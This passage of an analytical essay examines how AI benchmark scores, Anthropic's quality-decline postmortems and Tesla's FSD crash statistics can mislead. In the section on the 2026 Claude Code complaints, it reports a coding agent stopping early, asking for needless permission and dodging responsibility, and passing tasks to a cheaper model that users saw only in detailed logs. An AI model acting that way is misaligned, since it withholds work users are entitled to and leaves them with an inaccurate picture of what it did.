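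Meta's advertised input limit for Scout had a similar weakness, because a model can accept a long document without understanding it well. Meta said Scout could take in 10 million tokens (word fragments) at once, many times the length of a novel. In the same announcement, Meta said it had trained Scout on inputs of up to 256,000 tokens and relied on the model to generalise beyond that. Its evidence included retrieval tests, in which a model has to find a planted item in a long text. When the fiction site Fiction.live tested whether models could follow a complicated story of 120,000 tokens, Scout answered 15.6% of questions correctly and Maverick 28.1%, compared with 90.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

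### What "The Leaderboard Illusion" found

Three weeks after the launch, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the Arena's own practices had made episodes like this likely. Their data covered 2 million contests, 243 models and 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025, and included published votes, past versions of the leaderboard and contests they collected from the site.

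Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, a company that sells language models and had entered several in the Arena. They disclosed this, and said they started asking questions in November 2024 after noticing that the site rarely showed one of Cohere's models. LMArena, which replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, had its own reputation to protect. Because both sides had an interest in the outcome, the numbers they agree on are especially useful.

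The best-known finding is that a developer could privately test unreleased models on the Arena under code names and withhold any scores it disliked. Singh and colleagues counted 27 such models from Meta before Llama 4's release and 10 from Google. Including the Arena's separate leaderboard for models that interpret images brought Meta's total to 43. They found none from academic laboratories.

The team identified the owners by asking each anonymous model who had made it and looking for consistent answers, but models sometimes name the wrong developer. The observations also cover only January to March 2025, when Meta was preparing a launch and its rivals may not have been. More importantly, the researchers never saw the 27 private scores, so the study does not prove that Meta advertised its highest-scoring model, though that is a reasonable guess.

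Singh and colleagues wrote that an unstated policy on testing unreleased models favoured a few large companies. LMArena replied that it had published its policy in March 2024, that any developer could submit as many models as the site had room for, and that large laboratories submit more because they build more. It said it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since the start of 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. Singh and colleagues report only four from Cohere on the main leaderboard, all entered as part of their own study, but LMArena's count includes models that interpret images. Even if every developer could test several versions, the option would mainly benefit those who knew about it. LMArena largely conceded this point by promising to say explicitly that every developer may do so.

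### How much a company gains by picking the best score

Private testing can raise a company's published score even if all the versions tested are equally good. Suppose that Meta's 27 versions had all deserved 1,300 points. Each measured score would be 1,300 plus a random error, because it depends on which visitors voted and what they asked. If the typical size of that error (its standard deviation) is 10 points, the highest of the 27 scores will on average be 2.0 standard deviations above the true value, or about 1,320. A company that publishes only this score will have gained about 20 points from luck alone.

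The gain depends on the number of versions and the number of votes each receives. The figures below assume equally matched opponents, no ties and errors that follow a bell curve.

| Versions tested | Average excess of the best score, error of 10 points (about 1,200 votes each) | Average excess of the best score, error of 5 points (about 4,800 votes each) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 |
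| 5 | 12 | 6 |
| 10 | 15 | 8 |
| 27 | 20 | 10 |
| 50 | 22 | 11 |

The first few extra versions add the most points. Going from 27 versions to 50 adds only about two, while halving the error cuts the whole benefit in half.

Singh and colleagues also ran a simulation, but their paper gives two different results. In one place, testing ten versions raises the best score by about 100 points, and in another, testing 20 raises it by about 50. By the arithmetic above, the first result would need scores that spread by about 65 points and the second by about 27. LMArena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread arbitrarily and that nothing in the Arena's data supported it. LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. This looks sound, because the method behind the table gives 14 points for that case, or about 12 if a third of the votes are ties. Testing many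 versions therefore does raise the best score, but by far less than 100 points.

The team also tested the idea on the live site. In March 2025 they entered two identical copies of a small Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling LMArena they were the same. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models between them. LMArena replied that the margins of error overlapped, so the scores showed no real difference. That is correct, but a company that can enter the same model twice and keep the higher score benefits from this noise. The margins of error were roughly 20 points either way, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 10, the figure assumed above.

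Two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. Much of this gap may have been real. LMArena argued that any substantial gain must come from real improvement and that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. The arithmetic partly supports this. Suppose that the true scores of 27 versions vary by 20 points and the error is still 10. The top scorer will then appear about 45 points better than the average version, and about 36 of those points will be real. But a real gain here only means that the model is better at winning Arena votes, and the experimental Maverick showed that a company can achieve that with a style of answer it does not then release.

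LMArena's other defence was that the excess disappears as new users vote. If a version gained 20 points by luck over 1,200 votes, the excess will fall to about 10 after another 1,200 votes, and to about 2 by the time the total reaches 12,000. But launch publicity comes at the beginning, when the excess is largest. LMArena used to announce models that had been through private testing once they had 2,000 votes in total, when the excess for the best of 27 versions would still be around 16 points. It promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in after release. Its plans did not include a strict limit on the number of versions tested at a time, for example three, or permanent publication of every score, both of which Singh and colleagues had asked for.

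Luck can explain only a small part of the 30-place gap between Maverick's two versions. In the Cohere experiments, a 17-point gap spanned four other models and a 38-point gap spanned nine, so 20 points would amount to about five places if scores were equally close together near the top. Most of Maverick's gap must therefore come from the tuning.

### Unequal access to the votes

Every contest also gives a developer a free example of what Arena visitors ask. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models (models that anyone can download, though usually without the data and code behind them) shared 29.7%. This was partly because the site showed some companies' models much more often. On their busiest days, single models from Google and OpenAI took part in up to 34% of contests, compared with at most 3.3% for the start-up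 Reka. Access to the data also differed. A company that runs its own model sees every question the model receives, while a developer whose model runs on someone else's servers could request only 20% of the data from that model's contests.

LMArena said that the paper put the share of open models at 8.8% when the true share was 40.9%. The lower figure covers only fully open-source models, whose makers publish much more than the finished model. Adding the paper's own figure for open-weight models brings the total to 38.5%, close to LMArena's. LMArena also said that it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, because visitors prefer good answers. That explanation is plausible and involves no favouritism, but the companies already ahead still receive the most data.

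In one experiment, training on Arena data made a model much better at Arena questions but no better at general ones. Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a Cohere model that differed only in the share of Arena data in the final stage of training: none, 30% or 70%. They then compared each copy with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult Arena questions, with GPT-4o as the judge. The copies won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of the comparisons, respectively. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, they scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%. Repetition helps to explain the improvement on Arena questions, since 7.3% of the questions that Cohere's models received in December 2024 were repeated word for word in January.

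LMArena objected to the paper's headline figure, a relative gain of 112%, because ArenaHard is a fixed test scored by an AI judge, not by human votes. The objection is partly fair. Singh and colleagues chose ArenaHard because its rankings had a 98.6% correlation with the Arena's, but a correlation among ordinary models might not hold for one trained specially on Arena-style questions. The experiment shows that a company could train for the Arena without improving its model in general, but not how many Arena points this would add or which companies did it.

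The last problem is the removal of old models. Of the 243 public models, 205 had almost stopped appearing, although the official list of retired models named only 47. Retirement affected 80% of the companies' closed models and 88% to 89% of the open ones. Removing models matters because the Bradley-Terry method uses shared opponents to compare models that never meet. In one simulation, four models competed on two kinds of task, and the second kind gradually became more common. When the researchers retired one model halfway through, the final ranking of all four changed, because the retired model's score still reflected the old mix of tasks. Something similar could happen on the real site, where the share of questions in languages other than English rose from 23.9% to 43.5% in less than two years. LMArena promised to mark retired models clearly.

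### Claude Fable 5: 93% or 56%

A year after Llama 4, testers again had trouble establishing which product they had tested. Claude Fable 5 was the public version of Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's most capable model at the time, with extra safeguards. Automatic filters checked each question before it reached the model and flagged those about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or AI engineering (where Anthropic also applied limits that users could not see). In Anthropic's own apps, an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the flagged questions. Developers who connected their software directly to Fable 5 received a refusal unless they had chosen to have Opus 4.8 answer instead.

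*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, describes how this affected scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The testing firm Vals AI reported that Fable 5 got 93.18% right and ranked second when Opus 4.8 answered the flagged questions. When the firm counted every refusal as a wrong answer, Fable 5 scored 55.56% and ranked 94th.

Both scores are correct. The higher one is the share of questions a customer will get answered correctly with the substitute switched on, and the lower one is the share for a developer who has not switched it on. But neither directly measures how good Fable 5 itself is at science. Opus 4.8 supplied the 37.6 points between them, so about 40% of the correct answers in the "Fable 5" score came from another model. The two scores also imply that Fable 5 answered between 56% and 62% of the questions itself and got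 at least 89% of those right. Nobody outside Anthropic could measure how the underlying model would have done without the filters, because Mythos 5 was not publicly available.

How much refusals lower the score depends heavily on the subject. They matter for a biology laboratory but not for a law firm. On Vals AI's overall index, which covers economically useful tasks, counting refusals as failures lowered the score only from 75.14% to 74.92%. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long computer tasks, the filters interrupted about 35% of the work. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone, compared with 23.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. With the interrupted tasks included, Fable 5 scored 22.0% and GPT-5.5 scored 24.0%.

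Evaluators handled this differently. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, accepted the substitute's answers, which made up about 8% of its index, and ranked Fable 5 first. The ARC Prize Foundation refused to run its private reasoning test because Anthropic required all users to let it keep their questions for 30 days, and the foundation did not want to hand over its own. Anthropic's programming tool recorded a switch to Opus 4.8 in a separate log and not in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to learn which model they had scored.

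This is a weaker case of distortion than Maverick. Customers could buy the combination that scored 93.18%, but they could not run the version of Maverick that scored 1417. The refusals also lowered Anthropic's score under the stricter count. A claim that "Fable 5 scores 93% on graduate science" would still mislead a reader who did not know about the substitute.

### How well headline scores predict use

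Small decisions by a tester can change a score even when nobody disputes which model was tested. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis first marked Llama 4 Scout wrong when it wrote "The best answer is A" instead of using the expected format. After the firm began accepting such replies, Scout's index score rose from 36 to 43.

Readers can rarely compare a model's benchmark score with one reported by someone else. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models and found that only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. Where several organisations had reported on the same measure, their results differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Many of these differences probably have innocent causes, such as different instructions to the model or different limits on the length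 of its answers. But 96.5% of the results lacked at least one of the basic settings needed to repeat the test. In a comparison of reports on the same tests, developers had provided none of these settings and outsiders had provided only 16.6%.

Even an accurate score may predict little about a particular job. Singh and colleagues note that Arena visitors include more software developers than a cross-section of customers would, and that a published sample of 33,000 conversations contained dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer. The site also limits questions to 12,000 characters, which rules out most long documents. An index that combines many benchmarks avoids some of these problems, but it can hide differences that matter to a buyer. On Epoch AI's index, the released Maverick scores 132, and a model that the French company Mistral released a month later scores 133. On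 a set of hard mathematics problems, Maverick got 73% right and the Mistral model 82%. A buyer who needs a model for mathematics would learn more from the mathematics scores than from the index, and still more from trying both models on its own work.

A score based on one try per question can also hide inconsistency. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get five attempts in a row right only 86% of the time. The single-try figure is a fair guide for someone who reads each answer before using it, but a company that leaves a model to carry out long tasks unsupervised needs the lower figure.

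## Complaints that Claude got worse, and Anthropic's explanations

A company can change how a model runs at any time, so a benchmark score may not describe the model that customers use months later. Users of Anthropic's Claude complained in the summer of 2025, and again in the spring of 2026, that its answers had become worse. Many suspected that Anthropic was saving computing power. Anthropic blamed bugs in 2025, and a mixture of bugs and bad decisions in 2026. The 2025 explanation holds up well, while the 2026 explanation is convincing about what changed but less so about why.

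Complaints that a model has got worse are weak evidence on their own, because users' projects grow harder, their expectations rise, and a run of bad answers can happen by chance. When people said in April 2024 that Claude 3 had declined, Jason Clinton of Anthropic replied that the model was a fixed file, every server loaded the same copy, and the company saw nowhere that drift could occur (quoted in Willison, 2024). The 2025 bugs showed that answers can get worse even when the file stays the same.

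### Three bugs in the summer of 2025

By late August 2025, developers were sharing examples of broken code and contradictory answers online. Some guessed that Anthropic was throttling Claude or had quietly changed the model, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*. On September 9, Anthropic acknowledged two bugs in a status page notice headed *Model output quality* (2025). *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025), published on September 17, gave the company's full account and described three bugs.

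The earliest problem was a routing error. From August 5, Anthropic's system sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs, which made the answers worse. On August 29 engineers changed how the system spread work between servers, and the share rose to 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted. The share of users affected can be far higher than the share of requests because busy users send many messages. If the system had routed every message independently, someone who sent 45 messages at the original rate would have had a 30% chance of at least one being misrouted. But the system tended to keep a conversation on the same server, so the bad answers were concentrated among some users.

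The other two bugs affected how the servers choose words. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and software then picks one of the more likely tokens at random. On August 25 Anthropic misconfigured servers that use Google's TPU chips. These servers occasionally gave a high probability to a token that made no sense, such as Thai characters in an English answer. The problem lasted until August 28 for two Opus models and until September 2 for Sonnet 4.

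In the same week, Anthropic rewrote the code that selects tokens. To save time, that code found the most likely tokens approximately, and a fault in the compiler (the program that turns code into instructions for the chip) sometimes made it drop the most likely token. An older patch had hidden the fault until the rewrite removed that patch. Anthropic confirmed that the fault affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and thought it might have affected Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. It did not publish the share of requests affected by either of these bugs. A commenter in a Hacker News discussion, also titled *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), complained about the missing figure for the compiler fault.

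Anthropic said that it never reduces quality because of "demand, time of day, or server load" and that bugs alone had caused the problems. There is good reason to believe this about these three faults. The company gave dates, mechanisms and code that reproduced the compiler fault, all of which outside engineers could have contradicted. Inserting stray Thai characters would not have saved computing capacity. The worst hour fell on a US holiday weekend, when there would be less reason to ration a tool that people mostly use at work. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes an engineer at OpenAI, a competitor, praising the write-up.

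The general denial is harder to check. Todd Underwood, Anthropic's head of reliability, wrote that the company had also had "capacity and reliability problems throughout much of July and August", according to InfoQ. Two of the three bugs arose in code meant to make Claude run faster. A chip shortage can therefore lower quality without anyone deciding to lower it, because engineers take shortcuts to save computing time and some of them fail. After one such shortcut failed, Anthropic switched to an exact method and accepted a small loss of efficiency.

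Anthropic's tests had not caught the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also kept engineers from reading many of the conversations that had gone wrong, a problem Willison (2025) highlighted. The company promised more sensitive tests and said it would run them continuously on the live service.

### Three changes to Claude Code in spring 2026

Six months later, Anthropic's tests again missed problems that users had noticed. The company published *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* on April 23, 2026, tracing a new wave of complaints to three changes in Claude Code and two related products.

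| Change | In effect | Stated purpose | Computing power per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort cut from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Shorter waits; users' limits last longer | Less |
| Old reasoning deleted after an hour's pause | March 26 to April 10 | Faster and cheaper return to an old session | Less by design, probably more once the bug struck |
| Limits on the length of Claude's messages | April 16 to April 20 | Opus 4.7 was too wordy | Less |

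Reasoning effort controls how long Claude works on a problem before it answers. More effort generally gives better answers but takes more time and tokens. Anthropic said that at high effort some users waited so long that the program seemed frozen. In its own tests, medium effort gave "slightly lower intelligence with significantly less latency" on most tasks. A dialog box told users about the switch to medium, and Anthropic later made the setting easier to see, but most people stayed on medium. After more complaints, Anthropic restored the higher setting and called the cut "the wrong tradeoff".

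Anthropic deleted old reasoning to save computing work when a user returned to a paused session. Claude Code sends the conversation so far with each new message, and the servers keep a processed copy, called a cache, to avoid processing it all again. After an hour's pause that copy is gone, and the servers must process the whole conversation again. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, gave the extreme example of a 900,000-token session, in which the next message alone would use up a significant part of a user's limit, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). Anthropic meant to delete the old reasoning once, when the user came back, but a bug deleted it again at every later step, so Claude kept working without a record of why it had chosen its approach. Each deletion also made the cached copy useless, which Anthropic believes is why some users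 reached their limits so fast.

Under the length limit, Claude was to write no more than 25 words between actions and 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of testing had shown no harm. During the investigation Anthropic ran a broader set of tests, and on one of them both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 did 3% worse. Outsiders would have struggled to notice such a drop. If a model normally completes half its tasks and loses three percentage points, a tester needs more than 4,000 attempts with each version to detect the loss reliably. The length limit lasted four days and came after most of the complaints, so it probably explains few of them.

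### Laurenzo's logs and Cherny's reply

The most detailed complaint came from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD. On April 2 she filed a report on GitHub, a site where developers share code and report faults. It drew more than 2,200 reactions, according to VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*. She had used Claude to analyse 6,852 of her stored Claude Code sessions, which contained 17,871 blocks of reasoning and 234,760 tool calls (actions such as opening or editing a file). The sessions came from four projects, according to *Claude Code's Performance Degrades Significantly*.

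Her main finding was that Claude was reading less code before making edits. The average fell from 6.6 reads per edit to two, according to Claw Times, which took the figures from The Register. A script that detected Claude dodging responsibility, stopping early or asking for needless permission had never been triggered before March 8, but it went off about ten times a day for the rest of that month. Laurenzo also estimated that the depth of Claude's reasoning had fallen by about 67% by late February.

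Cherny answered on April 6 and copied his reply to the Hacker News thread *Issue: Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks*. He said a recent update hid Claude's reasoning text from users, because leaving out the summaries saved time. Saved transcripts no longer contained that text, he said, so Claude could have mistaken hidden reasoning for missing reasoning when it analysed them. He added that two other changes, the medium default and "adaptive thinking", would have affected how long Claude reasoned. Adaptive thinking, introduced on February 9, let Opus 4.6 decide how long to think.

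Cherny's objection applies to only part of the analysis. Hiding the reasoning text could distort an estimate of reasoning depth, but it could not affect the count of how often Claude opened a file, because the logs recorded those actions separately. A commenter in the thread who claimed to have written the report also said that the reasoning had begun to change before Anthropic hid it.

The analysis is limited because it covers one team and has no comparison group. One commenter suggested that the team's many AI agents had added so much code that the projects had become hard to work on. Another pointed to an independent tracker of Claude Code that showed no decline. Several users, especially those who gave Claude small, well-defined tasks, said they had noticed no decline either. A tracker that runs short tasks could easily miss a bug that appears only after an hour's pause, though it should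 be more likely to detect a large fall in reasoning.

InfoQ judged that the symptoms Laurenzo reported closely match the three causes Anthropic identified. That judgment is fair for March, but all three changes came after late February, when she says reasoning had already fallen by two-thirds. If that fall was real, it had another cause, and the obvious candidate is adaptive thinking, which Anthropic left out of the postmortem. People who replied to a later comment by Cherny, who posts as bcherny, took it as an admission that adaptive thinking sometimes allotted too little reasoning.

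The other measurements are weaker evidence of a decline. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Dave Kennedy, head of the security firm TrustedSec, said his team had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code. The same article cites tests by the security company Veracode in which Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of coding tasks, compared with 51% for the older Opus 4.1. Veracode's figures show that Claude's code was often insecure, but they are not evidence of a decline in March.

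### Was Anthropic short of computing power?

Anthropic has said that growth strained its computing capacity. On April 20, three days before the postmortem, it announced a large computing deal with Amazon and said that its annualised revenue had passed $30 billion, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025. It added that growth in consumer use had "impacted reliability and performance" for free, Pro, Max and Team users, especially at peak hours. In May its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told developers that the company had planned for tenfold annual growth and had seen 80-fold growth, "and so that is the reason we have had difficulties with compute", as VentureBeat reports. The 80-fold figure is an annualised rate for a single quarter, which means that usage roughly tripled in three months. Anthropic's plan allowed for growth of about 80% in that time, so demand ended the quarter at around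 1.7 times what the company had prepared for.

Customers could see the strain. Anthropic's main services were available about 99.1% of the time, which would mean almost 80 hours of downtime in a year, according to Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*. The company tightened its usage limits at peak hours. For two weeks in March, it doubled off-peak limits under the *Claude March 2026 usage promotion* (2026), which gave people a reason to work at quieter times. It also tried removing Claude Code from the $20 plan for about 2% of new subscribers.

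The shortage explains the usage limits and probably some of the outages, but it is harder to say whether it explains the worse answers. Anthropic designed all three changes to Claude Code to use less computation per request. Using less computation shortens the user's wait and makes a usage limit last longer, which are the reasons Anthropic gave, but it also frees chips for other customers.

The stated reasons may be partly the same as the suspected one. Answers take longer when too many requests share too few chips, so long waits can be a symptom of a shortage. Usage limits exist because computing power is scarce and expensive, and helping users stretch their limits is also a way to ration it. In his reply to Laurenzo, Cherny described medium effort as a sweet spot on the "intelligence-latency/cost curve" without saying whose cost he meant. One Hacker News user, quoted by InfoQ, suspected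 that Anthropic deleted old reasoning to save money and that latency was "a convenient excuse".

Anthropic's later conduct is more informative. On April 7 it restored high effort, although it was still short of chips, and when Opus 4.7 came out it set that model's default higher still. About a month later it secured more than 220,000 Nvidia chips at a SpaceX data centre. In *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*, it announced that it was doubling Claude Code's five-hour limits for paying customers and ending the peak-hour reduction for Pro and Max accounts. Anthropic raised the default effort before it secured these chips but raised the limits only afterwards, which is some evidence that it was telling the truth about the default. The evidence is not strong, because customers were cancelling by April and the lower default may have been losing more money than it saved.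 Anthropic could also restore high effort because the limits still capped how much each subscriber used.

The commenter who claimed to have written Laurenzo's report made a more serious accusation, that Anthropic was shortening Claude's reasoning whenever its servers were busy. If that was true, the company's 2025 denial no longer held. Nothing in the postmortem supports the accusation, and the deletion bug is weak evidence against a deliberate scheme, because it made the servers process the same text again.

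Anthropic has records that could distinguish between these explanations, but did not include them in the postmortem. The documents behind the March 4 decision would show whether the team had set a target in seconds of waiting or in chips freed. Capacity forecasts from February would show what the people who approved the change knew about the coming shortage. The full test results would quantify "slightly lower intelligence". Checking the accusation about busy servers would require the average length of Claude's reasoning for each hour of the day, for the same effort setting and kind of task. If that average fell at peak hours every weekday, load was almost certainly involved.

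### What "our models" leaves out

Anthropic wrote in the April postmortem that "we never intentionally degrade our models". Strictly speaking, the model is the file of numbers that training produces. The product also includes the default effort setting, the system prompt (standing instructions that the company adds to each conversation), the parts of the conversation that Claude sees again, and the servers that run it all. Every change Anthropic described in April was to these other parts. Willison (2026) concluded that the complaints were "grounded in real problems" and that the models were not to blame.

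The sentence can therefore be true even if Anthropic knowingly makes answers worse. Anthropic chose medium effort after its own tests had shown slightly lower intelligence. A customer who asks whether the company has made Claude worse wants to know about the answers, regardless of which file changed. The sentence is misleading to that customer, but the distortion is mild because Anthropic disclosed the relevant facts further down the same page.

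In mid-April, Pro subscribers who used Claude's desktop version or Cowork, a related product, had no way to change the default, according to *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic could still reply that every default is a compromise between speed and quality and that many people prefer a faster tool, but not that anyone could turn the effort back up. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a research manager at Microsoft, wrote on X that Claude Code was "extremely sloppy" even with effort set to the maximum. The lower default cannot explain his complaint, though the deletion bug might.

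This sentence is worded differently from the 2025 postmortem, but the change probably means little. In the postmortem, Anthropic ruled out demand, time of day and server load by name. The 2026 sentence names no cause and adds "intentionally", a word Anthropic had already used on its status page in September 2025. In April 2026, a spokesperson again denied that the company degrades its models to cope with demand.

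Both postmortems include admissions that hurt Anthropic. The company said that its tests, its code reviews and its own staff's use of the product had failed to catch the deletion bug, and that it had misjudged what users wanted. It also reset every subscriber's usage limits, which used computing power when it had little to spare. These admissions are much better evidence than the denials in the same postmortems. One admission also advertised a new model, since Anthropic reported that Opus 4.7, then a week old, found the deletion bug when given enough of the code, while Opus 4.6 did not.

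Anthropic made the admissions only under pressure. The 2026 postmortem came about seven weeks after the first change, as a software executive quoted by LeadDev pointed out. In the meantime, Nolan writes, the company had implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. By late April thousands of people had seen Laurenzo's figures, so a denial would have harmed Anthropic more than it had in March. The postmortems are therefore a poor guide to how the company treats faults that nobody has noticed. InfoQ mentions a possible example that Anthropic did not address. Users found that Claude Code was passing tasks to Haiku, a cheaper model, more often than they expected, which they could see only in detailed logs.

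Later incidents on Anthropic's status page involved failed requests, which software can count automatically. *Claude's latest wobble lands in a worse week* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that several models returned errors on June 23, 2026. *Degraded performance for Claude Fable 5.2* (2026), a notice Anthropic posted on November 27, also concerned failed requests, not worse answers. The company deployed a fix six minutes after the first notice. In the spring, the requests had succeeded and only the answers were worse. Anthropic began looking into those complaints in early March and removed the last of the three causes on April 20.

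## Crash statistics: Tesla and Waymo

A car crash leaves more evidence than a bad chatbot answer, such as airbag deployments, police reports and insurance payments. Since 2021, US regulators have also required companies to report crashes that involve automated driving. Tesla and Waymo both say their software drives more safely than people. Waymo's published comparison supports this claim, within limits, but Tesla's most advertised comparison does not, although a weaker claim based on Tesla's data may be true.

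Tesla sells Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which steers, brakes and changes lanes while the owner watches the road. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat. Both companies benefit if people believe their software is safe. In July 2025 Tesla's finance chief, Vaibhav Taneja, told investors that "a car on FSD being 10x safer" would drive sales at $99 a month, according to a Reuters investigation that Carrier Management (2026) republished. Waymo needs approval from cities and passengers who are willing to ride in its taxis.

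### What Tesla counts and what it compares

In mid-2026 Tesla was reporting one "major collision" per 5.3 million miles with FSD, against one per 660,000 miles for the average US driver, or about eight times fewer, according to the car news site Electrek. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter article hostile to Tesla, reports that by November the company was advertising nine times fewer.

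Tesla counts a collision as major if an airbag or another single-use restraint deploys. It attributes the collision to FSD if the software was on at any point in the five seconds before impact. Tesla's figure for the average driver is the total miles traveled by all US vehicles divided by a federal estimate of how many vehicles were in crashes where at least one passenger car was towed.

Many crashed cars are towed even though their airbags never deployed, so this method counts crashes for the average driver that Tesla leaves out of its own total. Marco Benedetti, a University of Michigan researcher and former statistician at the federal road safety agency (NHTSA), redid an earlier version of the comparison for Reuters, counting only airbag crashes for both Tesla and the average driver. This reduced Tesla's claimed advantage from ten times to about three times.

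Tesla defends the towing data as the closest match among the federal sources. One alternative consists mostly of crashes that only damaged property, and another covers only deaths. Tesla also wrote that its assumptions could push the US average in either direction. But the federal data it chose included crashes in which airbags deployed, so a closer match was available in the same source.

The age of the cars also matters. The average Tesla is 4.1 years old and the average US vehicle 12.8, and most new cars of any make now have automatic emergency braking and similar features. Tesla's figures from July 2026 help separate the effect of the car from that of the software. IT之家's *特斯拉公布欧洲FSD最新安全数据* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives them as 5.5 million miles per major collision with FSD and 2.2 million for Teslas that people drove themselves with the active safety features on. By Tesla's measure,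 a Tesla without FSD is 3.3 times safer than the average vehicle, so FSD can account for no more than the remaining factor of 2.5.

The 3.3 figure may come mostly from counting tow-away crashes. With Benedetti's correction, the average US driver would travel roughly two million miles per airbag crash, about the same as a person driving a Tesla manually.

### How road type can create a safety advantage

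Cars crash less often per mile on highways than in cities, so software that people use mainly on highways will look safe even if it does nothing. Suppose that highways have 0.5 crashes per million miles and city streets have 2, whoever is driving. (These figures are invented.) People use the software for 90% highway miles, while ordinary driving is 30% highway. The crash rates per million miles are then:

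Software: 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.65

Ordinary driving: 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 2 = 1.55

The software looks 2.4 times safer, although it has prevented no crashes.

Tesla's ten-times claim had this flaw because it pooled FSD with Autopilot, an older and simpler system intended for highways, and compared the result with driving of every kind. When Tesla removed Autopilot from the calculation in November 2025, its claim fell to seven times. Tesla now publishes separate highway and city figures, but it estimates the average driver's crash rate on each because the federal data have no matching breakdown. It splits the national total in the proportions it sees among its own manually driven cars.

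Tesla's *Article 39*, a set of evidence the company prepared to win approval for FSD in Europe, is far more informative than the advertising. It gives crashes and miles in North America from January to October 2025 for four kinds of road, including arterials (main roads for through traffic) and collectors (busy streets within a town). Tesla says the data went through months of auditing with the Dutch vehicle authority. *Article 39* compares FSD with Teslas that people drove by hand with active safety features, which removes the tow-truck problem and most of the difference in age.

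| Road | Share of FSD miles | Share of manual miles | Major collisions per million miles, FSD | Major collisions per million miles, manual | Manual rate ÷ FSD rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 63% | 46% | 0.118 | 0.213 | 1.8 |
| Arterial | 11% | 10% | 0.144 | 0.459 | 3.2 |
| Urban collector | 22% | 33% | 0.383 | 0.760 | 2.0 |
| Local street | 4% | 11% | 0.597 | 0.999 | 1.7 |
| All roads | 100% | 100% | 0.200 | 0.507 | 2.5 |

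If the manual drivers had kept their crash rate on each kind of road but driven the same mix of roads as FSD, they would have had about 0.39 major collisions per million miles. That would reduce FSD's advantage from 2.5 times to 2.0. With 382 FSD collisions in the data, chance alone could put the 2.0 figure anywhere between about 1.8 and 2.2. Highway driving explains some of FSD's advantage over hand-driven Teslas, but not most of it.

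### What the remaining factor of two may contain

Drivers decide when to switch FSD on. If they turn it off in a snowstorm, the storm's risk is counted under manual driving. In its evidence to European officials, Tesla says it did not control for weather, lighting, traffic density or the difficulty of the situation, and rightly tells readers to treat the results as "observational associations", not causal estimates. Tesla gives American customers a less careful account on its public safety page, which calls the improvement from FSD "clear and undeniable".

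The five-second rule also favours FSD. The federal reporting rule covers crashes up to 30 seconds after a driver-assistance system was on. If FSD drifts towards a barrier and the driver grabs the wheel seven seconds before hitting it, Tesla counts the crash as manual. Phil Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who studies the safety of automated vehicles, points out another gap, writing in *New Tesla FSD safety data* that he knows of several fatal crashes for which Tesla says it never received data because the damage was so severe.

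At the manual crash rates, FSD's miles would have produced about 750 major collisions, compared with the 382 that Tesla counted. Tesla would have had to miss roughly as many collisions as it counted for FSD's whole advantage to disappear. Late takeovers and wrecked transmitters probably do not account for that many, but together with drivers' habit of driving the hard miles themselves, they might explain the whole difference. Koopman says a like-for-like comparison could show FSD to be more dangerous than manual driving, "Or not." That is perhaps too dismissive of a twofold difference that appears on every kind of road, but nobody outside Tesla has the data to give a firmer answer.

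Tesla could settle much of the question by offering FSD free to a random half of the owners who don't have it, then counting all crashes in both groups, whether the software was on or off. Neither the weather nor the choice of road would bias the result.

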